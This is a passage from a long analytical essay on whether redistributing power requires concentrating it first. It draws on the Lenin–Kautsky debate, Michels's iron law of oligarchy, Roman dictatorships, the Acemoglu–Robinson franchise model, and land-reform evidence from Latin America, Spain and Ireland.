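Lenin answered Kautsky before the end of 1918. He ridiculed the idea that democracy protects minorities, pointing to the treatment of strikers in America and Switzerland and the persecution of socialists who opposed the war. These abuses were real, but they are a reason to strengthen the protection of minorities and give no grounds for expecting better from a party that nobody can restrain. Kautsky had also cited an 1872 speech in which Marx said that workers in England and America might win peacefully. Lenin replied that both countries had since acquired large armies and bureaucracies.

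Trotsky joined the Bolsheviks in 1917 and later disowned his early pamphlet. By 1920 he was in charge of the Red Army and had written his own book against Kautsky. In the English edition, *Dictatorship vs. Democracy (Terrorism and Communism)* (1922), he accuses Kautsky of reducing the conquest of power to winning a majority in some future election, which would force a socialist minority to submit to its opponents until then. He adds that the revolution had fallen to a young working class in a backward country, and that this class faced almost superhuman difficulties.

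Trotsky also returned to the charge of substitution, now saying that the Communists expressed the workers' fundamental interests, so the party had not replaced the workers. In 1904 he had written that a party could not count on interests deduced from theory, only on the conscious and organised will of the workers. No vote or strike could count against his later position. He also argued that the state would become most ruthless just before it disappeared, as a lamp flares up before going out. Anyone who accepts this can take growing repression as a sign that the plan is working.

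### Four mechanisms

The critics tend to run together four processes that call for different remedies.

| What goes wrong | A clear statement of it | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The holder's interests change | Bakunin on former workers | Ordinary pay, short terms, a job to return to |
| Ambitious people seek the office | Bakunin on revolutionaries who want to replace the government with their own | Choosing holders by lot |
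| The organisation acquires needs of its own | Trotsky on the party committees | A fixed closing date, funds that others control |
| People who object lose the means to do so | Luxemburg on public life | Independent courts, newspapers and armed forces |

Lenin's opponents in 1903 and 1904 already disagreed about whether the problem was a leader's ambition or the needs of the organisation. Cliff, in *Trotsky*, reports that Julius Martov expected any hyper-centralised party to degenerate into a bureaucracy run by a leader, while Georgi Plekhanov accused Lenin himself of Bonapartism. A better leader would have solved the problem if Plekhanov was right, but would have changed little if Martov was. Anarcho, in *Review of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*, defends Bakunin's analysis from an anarchist position but rejects his claim that Marx dreamed of political dictatorship. Anarcho thinks Marxists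 would create a new ruling class despite their best intentions.

Leaders may want to keep power because their interests have changed, because they are ambitious, or because their organisation needs them to, and they can keep it because the people who would object have been silenced. Keeping courts, newspapers and rival forces therefore protects a society better than choosing its leader carefully, because a society that has them can survive a bad choice.

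Silencing objectors can also make it harder for a ruler who sincerely wants to step down to do so. If nobody else has been able to run a party, a newspaper or a court for 20 years, there may be hardly anyone able to hold on to the power he gives up. Sun Yat-sen meant his period of tutelage to give people practice in governing themselves, but if Luxemburg is right, a long period without free public life would leave them with even less practice.

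### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

Robert Michels, a German sociologist and former Social Democrat, developed these suspicions into a general law in *Political Parties* (1911). He focused on socialist parties and trade unions because they were committed to equality. He reasoned that if a few leaders came to dominate even these organizations, the same would happen in any organization.

A political party with 30 members can settle everything in one room. Once it has 30,000, they have to elect delegates. Editing a newspaper, negotiating and managing money take time and skill, so the party starts paying people to do these jobs. These officials soon understand the party's business better than anyone who might replace them, and they control its newspaper, funds and agenda. Most members have other things to do, seldom come to meetings and are grateful that somebody else does the work.

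By this stage the officials also have more to lose. A metalworker who has spent ten years as an editor or a member of parliament cannot easily go back to the factory. His living depends on the party, so he comes to treat its survival as the goal and avoids actions that might provoke the government into banning it. When critics appear, the officials outvote them or offer them posts. If the critics win anyway, they become the new officials and face the same pressures. Michels concluded that organization always leads to oligarchy.

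Michels's law is as much a problem for Bakunin as for Lenin, because free associations are organisations too and need secretaries and treasurers as they grow. In the simple model, the dispersed route has a 0.9 chance of sharing control after a victory, which is far too high if Michels is right. If that chance were 0.3, the route's overall chance of redistributing control would fall from 0.18 to 0.06, just below the concentrated route's 0.07.

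### Printers and wikis

*Union Democracy* (1956), by the American sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, examined an exception to the pattern of leaders holding on to power: the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. For decades two organised parties had competed to run the union, and sitting officers regularly lost elections. The researchers studied its history and voting records and interviewed printers in New York.

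They attributed its democracy to several conditions. Strong local unions predated the national one and kept much of their independence. Officers earned little more than skilled printers, so losing office was bearable. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together in clubs and societies, where they picked up political skills and heard news the leadership did not control. Printers also had similar jobs and incomes, so neither party had much to fear from the other's victory.

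One lasting exception is enough to show that the iron law does not always hold. But Lipset and his colleagues picked the union because it was unusual, so their study cannot show how rare such cases are. Reformers also could not easily copy the union's conditions, several of which grew out of the printers' trade and the union's early history.

Estimating how common the tendency is requires studying many organisations. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, used the complete records of 683 wikis, which are websites that volunteers write and edit together. Each wiki has administrators with special powers, such as blocking users. Shaw and Hill found that as wikis gained contributors, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. Existing administrators did more of the work of running the site and more often undid edits by experienced contributors. As *Deconstructing written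 rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) summarises the result, a few early users can monopolise the positions of authority. The paper treats it as unsettled whether open-source software projects follow the same pattern.

The wiki study is better evidence of a general tendency than the examples Michels chose. Some of the pattern may simply reflect that an established site needs fewer new administrators than a young one. Wiki contributors can also copy the pages and start again elsewhere, a protection that a state's subjects usually lack. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how leaders become entrenched than about whether anyone could remove a ruler with an army.

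### Rulers who did step down

There seem to be exceptions to Bakunin's claim that every dictatorship seeks only to perpetuate itself. George Washington resigned his command of the victorious American army in 1783. Sun's party eventually allowed elections in Taiwan that it could lose.

Defenders of the claim can explain such cases by arguing that the holder never had concentrated power, that he was about to lose it anyway, or that he gave up only the title and kept the power. Any of these may be true in a particular case. But if defenders decide whether power was concentrated only after seeing whether the holder kept it, their claim becomes true by definition. They need to judge how concentrated the power was from what was known beforehand, such as who commanded the troops and who could dismiss the ruler.

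These exceptions don't rule out the more modest claim that handovers happen but are rare. Whether that claim counts against concentrating power depends on how rare handovers are. None of these critics estimated a rate, and it can't be estimated from a list of only the revolutions that went wrong.

Any such count also needs a time limit. By the time Taiwan held competitive elections, anyone still alive who had been an adult in Sun's lifetime was over 80.

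## The case for limited mandates and bargains

Lenin wanted revolutionaries to take power from everyone else, while Bakunin wanted nobody to hold it. Some reformers who reject both positions accept concentrated power as long as other people grant it, limit it and can end it. Others think reformers never need to concentrate power, because people with little power can make existing rulers share theirs by threatening them with something worse.

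### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic used limited mandates for about three centuries. Two consuls normally governed, and each could block the other. But in an emergency, one of them named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, and the other magistrates came under his authority.

Rome appointed a dictator for a stated task, such as fighting a war, holding an election when the consuls were too far away, or ritually hammering a nail into a temple wall to ward off plague. Lucius Manlius Capitolinus was appointed to hammer the nail in 363 BC but began raising troops for a war. He had to resign before he could march, and faced prosecution the following year.

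A Roman dictator could not draw on the treasury without the Senate's approval, and needed permission even to ride a horse. The consuls and tribunes stayed in office beneath him. The tribunes protected ordinary citizens and could veto official acts, though ancient writers disagree about how far they could obstruct a dictator. Some accounts say he had to leave office within six months, but recorded practice doesn't always fit this, and in the historian Livy's account, one dictator objects to such a limit as unorthodox. The evidence is clearer that custom required him to resign once he had finished his task, and most dictators did so quickly. In Livy's most famous example, Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army and resigned after 16 days.

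Romans began writing history only after the military dictatorship had lapsed, so stories like this one may be legends. Many later dictators also had less power to give up than the title suggests. Between 363 and 264 BC they won only five of about 75 triumphs, the parades for great victories, so many were probably stand-ins for busy consuls. Their soldiers were citizens who expected to go home after the campaign. This record is good evidence that people will return short-term power while their peers can punish them for keeping it, but much weaker evidence about a leader with a loyal army and no rival.

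Two such leaders revived the office after more than a century without dictators. Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war and in 82 BC had an assembly make him dictator "to write laws and reconstitute the state". The law set no time limit and gave him immunity for his past and future acts. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, rewrote the constitution in the Senate's favour, and resigned within about three years. Julius Caesar was dictator for 11 days in 49 BC and later for a year. He then received the office for ten years and, in early 44 BC, for life. A group of senators killed him within weeks. Mark Antony had the office abolished, but the old restraints did not return. When senators offered the dictatorship to Augustus in 22 BC, he refused it because he could rule without the title.

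### Protecting an order or replacing it

In *Dictatorship* (1921), the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, explained the difference between the early dictators and Sulla. A "commissarial" dictator suspends parts of a constitution to protect it. He acts for an authority that already exists and can recall him. A "sovereign" dictator wants to remove the existing order and create the conditions for a new one. He claims to act for the people, but they cannot recall him until he has built the institutions they would need to do it.

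Schmitt's main example of a sovereign dictatorship was the French National Convention, which had set aside its own constitution. Sulla's commission to reconstitute the state also fits the description. He resigned, so a sovereign dictator can leave office, but nobody could have forced him to.

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter set out eleven criteria for the commissarial kind in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). At the start, the emergency government must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitution, someone other than the people who will run it must decide to create it, and there must be specific provisions for ending it. While it lasts, it should follow legal requirements, go no further than the crisis demands and adopt no permanent measures. It should also represent everyone who wants to defend the constitution, and answer for everything it does. Finally,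 somebody other than the dictator should decide when it ends, it should not outlast the crisis, and the country should return as completely as possible to its previous condition.

Redistributors cannot meet all of these criteria. They do not want to return to the previous condition, so a land reform that lapses when the emergency ends has failed. They also mean to change the political order that would have to restrain them. A supreme court strong enough to hold a reformer to his mandate is also strong enough to protect the landowners' titles. If he replaces the judges to let the reform go ahead, he removes the people who could have stopped him later. Árbenz faced this choice in 1953 and urged Congress to impeach judges who had blocked his reform.

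The difficulty is smaller when a mandate redistributes assets rather than control. A congress could give a commissioner two years to divide up estates without touching elections, courts or the command of the army. The new ownership would be permanent, against Rossiter's advice, but other people would still decide when the commissioner had to leave office. A mandate to redistribute control is harder to limit, because it may change who sits in the body that is supposed to end it.

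Roman tradition includes one failure and one partial success of this kind. In 451 BC the Romans suspended the consuls and tribunes and gave ten men full authority to write a code of laws. According to Livy, a second board of ten refused to leave when its term ended, until ordinary citizens forced it out by leaving the city. In about 287 BC they left again, over debt, and the dictator Quintus Hortensius settled the dispute with a law that made their assembly's resolutions binding on everyone. He gave ordinary citizens more control and left the other offices in place. But he reportedly died in office, so he isn't an example of a dictator who stepped down.

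The main objection to limited mandates is that the limits hold only while someone other than the holder has the force to uphold them. The Senate, for example, had no army to use against Sulla's. Defenders can answer that this is a reason to choose the enforcer carefully, and that the enforcer need not be the group that stands to lose. Voters, or an army under separate command, might have no stake in the landowners' titles and still want the reformer to leave on time. But such enforcers may be hard to find. Guatemala's officers could end Árbenz's power but did not want to protect his reform.

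### Why an elite might give away the vote

The citizens who walked out of Rome won a share of control without putting a leader of their own in power. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) develops a formal model of this kind of bargain to explain why the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people who would use it to tax them.

In the model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt. Occasionally a war or a slump gives them a chance to revolt successfully, though a revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth. The elite can respond by taxing itself and paying the poor, or by extending the vote. If it does neither, the poor revolt.

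Paying the poor is cheaper, but their chance to revolt soon passes, and the elite then has no reason to keep paying. The poor therefore do not believe its promise of future transfers, which is the commitment problem again. If the poor have the vote, they set the tax themselves, even when there is no threat of revolt. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* adds that the problem arises only if the elite cannot pay enough within a single period to make revolution unattractive.

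The poor make up a share λ of the population. Each owns capital *h*ᵖ, and average capital is *H*. A unit of capital earns *A* in the market, where the government can tax it, or a smaller amount *B* at home, where it cannot. The highest workable tax rate is therefore (*A* − *B*)/*A*, because above it everyone would move their capital out of the market. In any year there is a probability *q* that the poor can revolt. A revolution leaves a fraction μ of all capital intact, which the poor then share. Income next year is worth β times as much as income now. The elite cannot prevent a revolution with transfers alone, and extends the vote, if

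*Bh*ᵖ + (*A* − *B*)*H* − β(1 − *q*)(*A* − *B*)(*H* − *h*ᵖ) < μ*AH*/λ

The first two terms on the left are a poor person's yearly income in a democracy. The third subtracts the transfers that would stop in quiet years. The right-hand side is a poor person's yearly income after a revolution.

In an invented country, λ = 0.8, *A* = 10, *B* = 8, μ = 0.32 and β = 0.9. Each poor person has 1 unit of capital and each rich person has 11, so *H* = 3. The highest workable tax rate is 20%.

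| Outcome | Yearly income of each poor person | Yearly income of each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 10 | 110 |
| Highest workable tax | 14 | 94 |
| After a revolution | 12 | 0 |

Suppose the poor can revolt about once in 20 years, so *q* = 0.05. The best the elite can offer without extending the vote is then worth a steady income of 14 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 4, or about 10.6. A revolution would bring the poor 12, so they would revolt. A single payment large enough to make up the difference would have to be 20 per poor person, but a year's taxes can provide at most 4. The elite therefore extends the vote, which gives the poor 14 a year and leaves each rich person with 94 instead of nothing.

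If the poor can revolt every second year, the offer is worth 14 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 12.2. They accept it, as they would for any *q* above 0.44, and the elite keeps the vote to itself. A better organised majority may therefore receive lasting transfers but no control, because its constant threat makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state decades before democracy.

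A 2018 note by Acemoglu and Robinson, also called *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, corrects the proposition that contains this condition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction. The condition is certainly too simple for intermediate values of *q*. If the poor expect to get the vote at the next crisis, they may accept one more round of transfers now, which gives the elite a reason to delay. In the invented country, the elite is therefore sure to extend the vote at the first crisis only if *q* is below about 0.07, so the case with *q* = 0.05 still holds.

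The bargain also depends on how much each side would lose. Reformers cannot credibly promise to compensate the old elite either, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) points out in a background paper on the economics prize it gave to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson. This hardly matters in the invented country, where voters can take at most 16 out of 110. But an elite that expected democracy to take everything would have little reason to prefer it to a revolution.

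### Did elites really bargain?

British history offers some support. Riots and protests preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Rioting broke out in London's Hyde Park in July 1866, a year before the second Reform Act, which expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

Historians who doubt that fear explains the 1867 act point to party competition. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the House of Commons, had helped defeat a milder Liberal bill the year before, and may have hoped that new voters would reward his party. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that his act increased the electorate by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest, and that the party lost the next election. Their reply is reasonable, though politicians do misjudge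 voters. The evidence for 1832 may be weaker than it looks. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Acemoglu and Robinson misread Grey's statements and made errors in presenting their evidence.

Revolutions abroad provide another test, because they can frighten rulers at home. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany.

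*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) poses a broader challenge. It tests several theories in which rulers deliberately choose to share power, including Acemoglu and Robinson's, against 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. At least one of these theories probably fitted between 22% and 39% of cases, depending on the definition of democratisation. Mistakes by rulers trying to keep power probably contributed to between 67% and 85%. Some rulers refused to compromise until it was too late, and others called votes they wrongly expected to win. Treisman also cites a study of 16 Western democratisations that found significant evidence of fear of revolution in only two.

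These findings undermine the idea of a calculated bargain more than the idea that pressure from below can redistribute power. A ruler who underestimates the opposition loses only if it is strong enough to defeat him. But reformers cannot count on their opponents' mistakes. Treisman also studied only cases in which democracy emerged, so his figures cannot show how often such pressure fails.

Another objection is that an elite can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that it cannot, because excluding people becomes difficult once they have formed parties. But in France, where the 1848 revolution brought in universal male suffrage, a law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year. The vote is a better guarantee than a promised payment only if the new voters can defend it.

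Supporters of concentrating power first can add that a credible threat of revolution already requires a disciplined organisation under one command. The model cannot test this claim, because it treats all the poor as a single player. But a movement that only needs to threaten can be less tightly organised than one that intends to govern. A strike committee can shut down a city even if its members are free to leave, and if the threat works, the committee never acquires an army or a treasury that it would later have to give up.

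### Wright's three strategies

In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright compared three ways of moving beyond capitalism. A "ruptural" strategy breaks with the old institutions and builds new ones in their place, as Lenin wanted. An "interstitial" strategy builds alternatives outside the state, such as workers' cooperatives, where the existing order leaves room for them. A "symbiotic" strategy works through existing institutions to win reforms that also solve problems for the people in power.

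Wright doubted that a rupture, or sudden break with capitalism, could succeed in a democracy. He argued that even if socialism eventually made most people better off, investors would first withdraw their money and production would fall. Voters might not wait for the recovery, and even an elected government would then have to abandon its programme or concentrate power so that voters could not remove it.

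Projects built outside the state are vulnerable because a government can close down any that start to threaten it. Wright accepted this, but thought that they could still improve people's lives and show that other arrangements work. Cooperatives also give their members practice in running things, a skill Sun Yat-sen had hoped his officials would teach.

Working through the state has the opposite weakness, because elites may stop cooperating when a reform no longer helps them. Wright replied that their interests partly depend on how strong the other side is. Employers prefer weak unions, but they may do better with very strong unions than with moderately strong ones, because a strong union can hold its members to a wage agreement, which gives the employer something to gain by keeping it too. The German case in Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests a limit to this, since a strongly organised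 group can win secure benefits without winning control.

Wright favoured combining the second and third strategies, with an occasional sharp break in a particular institution. He did not claim to know whether this could carry a society all the way to socialism.

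## Whether redistribution succeeds without concentrated power

Lenin, Bakunin and Wright differed partly over whether reformers can overcome powerful opponents without first gaining control over them, which is a question of fact. Land reform is a good test because owners cannot hide land or move it abroad, they have often had soldiers on their side, and researchers can count the hectares that changed hands.

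### Land reform under autocrats

The best evidence for concentrating power first is in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), a book by the political scientist Michael Albertus. Kay's review *Land Reform in Latin America* (2019) describes the three types of reform that Albertus distinguishes. In land redistribution, the state takes private land for less than its market value, or for nothing, and gives it to people who have little. In land negotiation, it pays the full price or more, and in land colonization, it settles people on land it already owns. Albertus's main claim about autocracy concerns only land redistribution. *On the Political Economy of Autocratic Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) cites his estimate that Latin American governments redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008, slightly more than the area of South Africa.

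In the chapter *A Theory of Land Reform* (2015), Albertus argues that large-scale land redistribution needs a split between rulers and landowners. A ruler whose supporters include landowners would break up his own coalition by taking their land. But a ruler who came to power without them can take their land to weaken a dangerous rival and show his own supporters that he depends on them. Giving the land to peasants also makes a rural revolt less likely. *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (2015) applies this reasoning to Peru, where the officers who seized power in 1968 broke up the large estates.

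Rulers also need to face few institutional constraints. A reform can fail if the legislature cuts off the money, the bureaucracy is loyal to the landowners or a court strikes down the law. Autocrats usually face fewer of these obstacles. *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America* (Albertus, 2015) reports that democracies where a simple majority can govern with little hindrance are more likely to redistribute than those with heavy checks and balances.

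Albertus's earlier working paper, *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, measures the effect in 19 countries from 1951 to 1990. For each country and year, he divided the area of private land that the state expropriated by the country's cultivable land. He left out settlement on public land and the titling of land that people already farmed. Following the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues, he classified each country as either a democracy or an autocracy based on whether contested elections decided who governed. He called redistribution extreme if the state took at least 3% of cultivable land in one year.

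| Latin America, 1951–90 | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years in the data | 359 | 401 |
| Average share of cultivable land expropriated each year | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Chance that extreme redistribution begins within five years | 6% | 24% |
| The same chance, using a graded scale of democracy | 8% | 22% |

The chances are estimates for a typical country. An autocracy was far more likely than a democracy to begin extreme redistribution, but it still had about a three-in-four chance of not doing so within five years. Concentrated power was therefore not enough to bring about extreme redistribution. This fits Albertus's theory, since many dictators governed in alliance with landowners.

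### Selection and reverse causation

Countries do not become autocracies at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. Mexico alone took 54 million of the roughly 140 million hectares in the working paper's data, and Cuba took 73% of its land area. Neither country switched between democracy and autocracy enough for Albertus to compare the two systems within it.

Albertus could make that comparison in 15 other countries. Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador and Peru redistributed significantly more under autocracy, and none of the 15 redistributed significantly more under democracy. When he also adjusted for every fixed difference between countries, the odds of extreme redistribution under autocracy fell from about five times the democratic odds to about three times, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. His tests suggested the adjustment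 was unnecessary. The effect is probably real, but less certain than the gap between 6% and 24% suggests.

Redistribution may also help to produce autocracy. In his doctoral thesis, *Political regimes and redistribution*, Albertus (2011) found that dictators who expropriated the elite tended to last longer than others. Dictators who secure their rule by taking land therefore add more autocratic years to the data. A revolution can also cause both the redistribution and the autocracy. Nicaragua's largest expropriation, 63% of its cultivable land, came in 1979, when insurgents overthrew the Somoza dictatorship. The collapse of the old army may explain the expropriation better than the new government's freedom from checks. But Albertus tested for revolution separately and found no statistically significant effect.

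The two largest reforms by democracies, in Guatemala and in Chile under Eduardo Frei and Salvador Allende, both ended in coups that returned much of the land. Defenders of concentration would predict such coups against reformers who do not control the army, so it is a weak objection to say that the coups cut the democratic record short. A better objection is that Albertus's measure counts the private land a state takes, and so leaves out the land that the military governments of Castillo Armas and Augusto Pinochet gave back. Kay raises the same problem when he asks whether Albertus examined how far autocrats had prevented or reversed reform.

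Albertus stresses that autocrats are unpredictable. A landowner who backs a coup cannot be sure which officers will take charge, and reformist ones might take everything. In his model, landowners therefore tolerate a democracy that takes a little, and voters ask for only a little because they fear a coup. Voters can demand more when reformist officers are stronger. But reformers who strengthen the presidency so they can redistribute run the same risk as the landowners, since someone else may soon hold the office.

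In *Seeds of Stability* (2017), which Kay also reviews, Ethan Kapstein finds no strong evidence that authoritarian governments are more likely to carry out land reform, and he criticises Albertus for minimising the role of foreign powers. Their disagreement may be partly over definitions, since Albertus's claim is about expropriation and Kapstein's is about land reform generally. Miguel Carter, who edited a book on Brazil's landless movement, agrees that the most radical reforms came in nondemocratic settings, but adds that they usually followed a social revolution or a foreign occupation, as in Japan after the Second World War.

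### Guatemala and the United States

Foreign intervention is the main rival explanation for Árbenz's fall. Under Decree 900, the government exempted small and medium-sized farms and paid owners the value they had declared for tax. For United Fruit this came to about $3 an acre, while the State Department demanded about $75 on the company's behalf. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration also feared communist influence in Guatemala, where communists had helped draft the decree. In August 1953 the administration approved the covert operation that sent in the exiles.

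Without American help, the landowners might well have lost. They had failed to stop the law in Congress, and a few hundred exiles could not have beaten an army that was willing to fight. But Che Guevara, who was then living in Guatemala City, concluded that a revolution had to replace the old army. Fidel Castro's government did this in Cuba after 1959. Castro's forces defeated about 1,400 CIA-backed exiles within three days of their landing at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961.

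Comparing five Latin American reforms helps to separate control of the army from the attitude of the United States.

| Reform | Had the reformers replaced the old army? | United States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1952–54 | No | Hostile | Coup, and most land returned |
| Chile under Frei, 1964–70 | No | Supportive | Reform continued |
| Chile under Allende, 1970–73 | No | Hostile | Coup, and much land returned |
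| Bolivia, from 1952 | Largely | Supportive | Reform survived |
| Cuba, from 1959 | Yes | Hostile | Reform survived an invasion |

Frei had only a president's ordinary authority over the army, yet Chile's landowners could not stop his reform on their own. Allende had the same authority but faced American hostility and fell, though he also took land faster and nationalised much of industry. Five hand-picked cases cannot settle much, but they suggest that reformers need control of the army more when a great power backs their opponents. But that control also let Castro govern without competitive elections until illness stopped him in 2006.

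### Barcelona, 1936–37

Spain's anarchists had more armed force behind them than Árbenz did, but chose not to use it to govern. In July 1936, members of the CNT, their trade union federation, helped loyal police defeat a military revolt in Barcelona and became the strongest armed group in the city. Lluís Companys, president of Catalonia's regional government, told the anarchist leaders that they were now in charge and offered to step down. Juan García Oliver, one of those leaders, later described the choice as one between an anarchist dictatorship and working with the other parties. A CNT assembly chose to work with the other parties.

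Workers took over factories, trams and workshops across the city within days. But the anarchists left the regional government in place and in September joined it as one party among several. The government rebuilt its police, and on 3 May 1937 they tried to seize the telephone exchange, which a workers' committee ran. Several days of street fighting followed, killing hundreds of people. CNT leaders appealed to their followers to stop fighting. Spain's central government then took charge of policing in Catalonia, the anarchists soon lost their seats in the regional government, and the state extended its control over the collectives.

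The Friends of Durruti, a group of anarchists who had organised that spring, traced the defeat to July 1936. Their pamphlet *Towards a Fresh Revolution* (1938) argued that the CNT had held power without any programme for using it. Surprisingly for anarchists, they proposed that union members elect a revolutionary junta with a limited mandate to run the war, public order and foreign relations. Its members would serve in turn, and the unions would run the economy. The CNT's leaders disowned the group.

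Their criticism explains well how the anarchists lost Barcelona to their own allies, but it explains much less about the war. A junta would still have had to fight General Francisco Franco, whom Germany and Italy were supplying. It would probably have lacked Soviet arms and the Spanish gold reserve, which the central government controlled, and the CNT was much weaker in other parts of Spain. Taking power in 1936 might have changed who governed Barcelona until Franco's army took the city in January 1939, but probably not what happened afterwards. Even so, while others controlled the police, the courts and credit, workers could keep their factories only as long as those others allowed it.

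### Ireland's Land Acts

Irish tenants bought out most of their landlords under a parliament that could remove any government. About 3% of Irish farmers owned their land in 1870, and by the First World War nearly two-thirds owned it or were buying it. The Land League, founded in 1879, organised tenants to withhold rent and to shun anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. An act of 1881 allowed special courts to set fair rents, and the courts cut rents by about a fifth. Under later acts, the state lent tenants the money to buy. The most generous, the Wyndham Act of 1903, let them repay it over 68½ years, usually in annual payments below their old rent, and gave landlords a 12% bonus on top of the price.

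Nobody involved in Irish land reform could decide the outcome alone. The League could not remove landlords, ministers needed a majority in the House of Commons, and Irish nationalist members sometimes held the balance there. Ireland is therefore a counterexample to the claim that redistribution always requires concentrated power. It does not refute the narrower claim that redistribution requires concentrated power when opponents command armed force, because Irish landlords relied on police and soldiers who answered to the British government. That government came to think that buying the landlords out was better than protecting them, and it could borrow cheaply enough to pay for this, which a poor state could not have done.

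This history is compatible with Albertus's theory, because British politicians and Irish landlords had drifted apart and a parliamentary majority faced few obstacles to making law. The main one was the House of Lords, which was full of landowners, and the Wyndham bonus helped to win them over. Most of the purchases would count as negotiation in his classification. But landlords sold after rent strikes and court-ordered rent cuts had reduced the value of their estates, so the bargain was not wholly voluntary. The process took more than 40 years, and farm labourers who had no tenancy gained little from it.

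Organised pressure has achieved less where landowners belong to the governing coalition. In Brazil, the Landless Rural Workers' Movement occupied estates, blocked roads and set up protest camps. According to Kay's reading of Carter's book, expropriations followed such mobilisation and declined, sometimes after a delay, when it weakened. The movement won land and kept much of its independence, even from a friendly government. But landowners kept their influence over the richer and more powerful of the two ministries responsible for farming, and land ownership remained highly unequal.

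### Taxes in democracies

Measuring redistribution by hectares of land leaves out the main way democracies redistribute. Davies and colleagues observe that dictatorships occasionally redistribute assets, while democracies normally tax incomes and pay transfers every year.

*Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, uses data from 1960 to 2010 to estimate what happens when countries become more or less democratic. The estimates account for lasting differences between countries and for past levels of taxation. In the preferred estimate, democracy raises tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16% in the long run, for example from 20% to about 23%.

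However, democracy had no consistent effect on inequality. The four economists suggest several reasons. Rich people may keep their influence by other means, the middle class may direct the extra spending to itself, and new freedoms may open up careers that widen income gaps. They also found some evidence that inequality rose after democratisation where land ownership was already very unequal. Income inequality is hard to measure in many countries, so a real effect is easy to miss. Still, the result weakens the case that the vote equalises incomes by itself.

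These estimates do not show that autocracy would do better. They compare democracies with autocracies of every kind, whereas reformers who concentrate power expect to resemble Castro rather than Pinochet. The evidence favours concentrated power for moving assets quickly from a hostile landed elite, and democracy for raising money year after year.

### Land without secure title

Albertus's later book, *Property without Rights*, examines what people could do with the land they received. *Conceptualizing and Measuring the Property Rights Gap* (Albertus, 2020), one of its chapters, measures whether the state had formally recorded a holding and whether the holder could defend it against other claims and transfer it. He used these criteria to class property rights as complete, partial or absent.

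According to *The Political Origins of the Property Rights Gap* (Albertus, 2020), authoritarian governments tended to take land from large owners and give it to peasants, but without secure property rights. Democracies often gave property rights to people who had received land earlier, but did not redistribute more land. *Evidence on the Rise and Fall of Property Rights Gaps* (Albertus, 2020) tests this on Latin America from 1920 to 2010 and finds that governments that withheld these rights also distorted crop prices in ways that made the recipients depend on the state. *Property Rights Gaps around the World* (Albertus, 2020) reports similar patterns in other regions.

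Mexico's programme was the longest. Kay estimates that about half the country's arable land went to communities called ejidos, whose members mostly worked family plots they could not sell or rent out. Albertus, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues (2016), in *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps*, studied Mexican states from 1917 to 1992. Governments gave out more land in election years and where rural unrest was more likely. Support for the PRI, which ruled for most of the century, declined more slowly in the states that received more land. A farmer who could not sell or mortgage his plot depended on the government for credit, so the officials who could grant or refuse it kept power over him long after he received his land.

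Governments can also have more innocent reasons to restrict land title. A ban on sales can stop a poor family from losing its farm to a moneylender after one bad harvest. Socialist governments may sincerely prefer collective farming, and weak governments may lack the surveyors to record every plot. Albertus finds that ideology and state capacity both play a part. But protecting a family from moneylenders doesn't require distorting the price of its crops. Albertus also compared land with the banks and natural resources that governments nationalised, and concluded that governments withheld land titles deliberately. His interpretation seems right for Mexico, although officials may have believed they were protecting farmers even as they gained votes from them.

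Davies and colleagues do not try to explain withheld titles, but in their model an autocratic ruler might give poor people land to keep power, because they would then gain less from democracy. The ruler levies no taxes, so people live on the income from their own land. Under democracy, the majority taxes all income and shares it equally. Suppose the average holding is 5 units and a poor farmer has 1. Democracy would raise his income by 4. If the ruler gives him 2 more units from a confiscated estate, democracy would raise his income by only 2.

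Farmers differ in their loyalty to the ruler, measured by how much income they would give up to keep him or to remove him. If their loyalty is spread evenly between giving up 6 units to keep him and giving up 6 units to remove him, the gift reduces the share of poor farmers who favour democracy from 83% to 67%. In the full model, the gift also changes their loyalty.

The ruler's expected income is

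*V* = (1 − π)(*R* + *L*ᵣ) + π*L̄*

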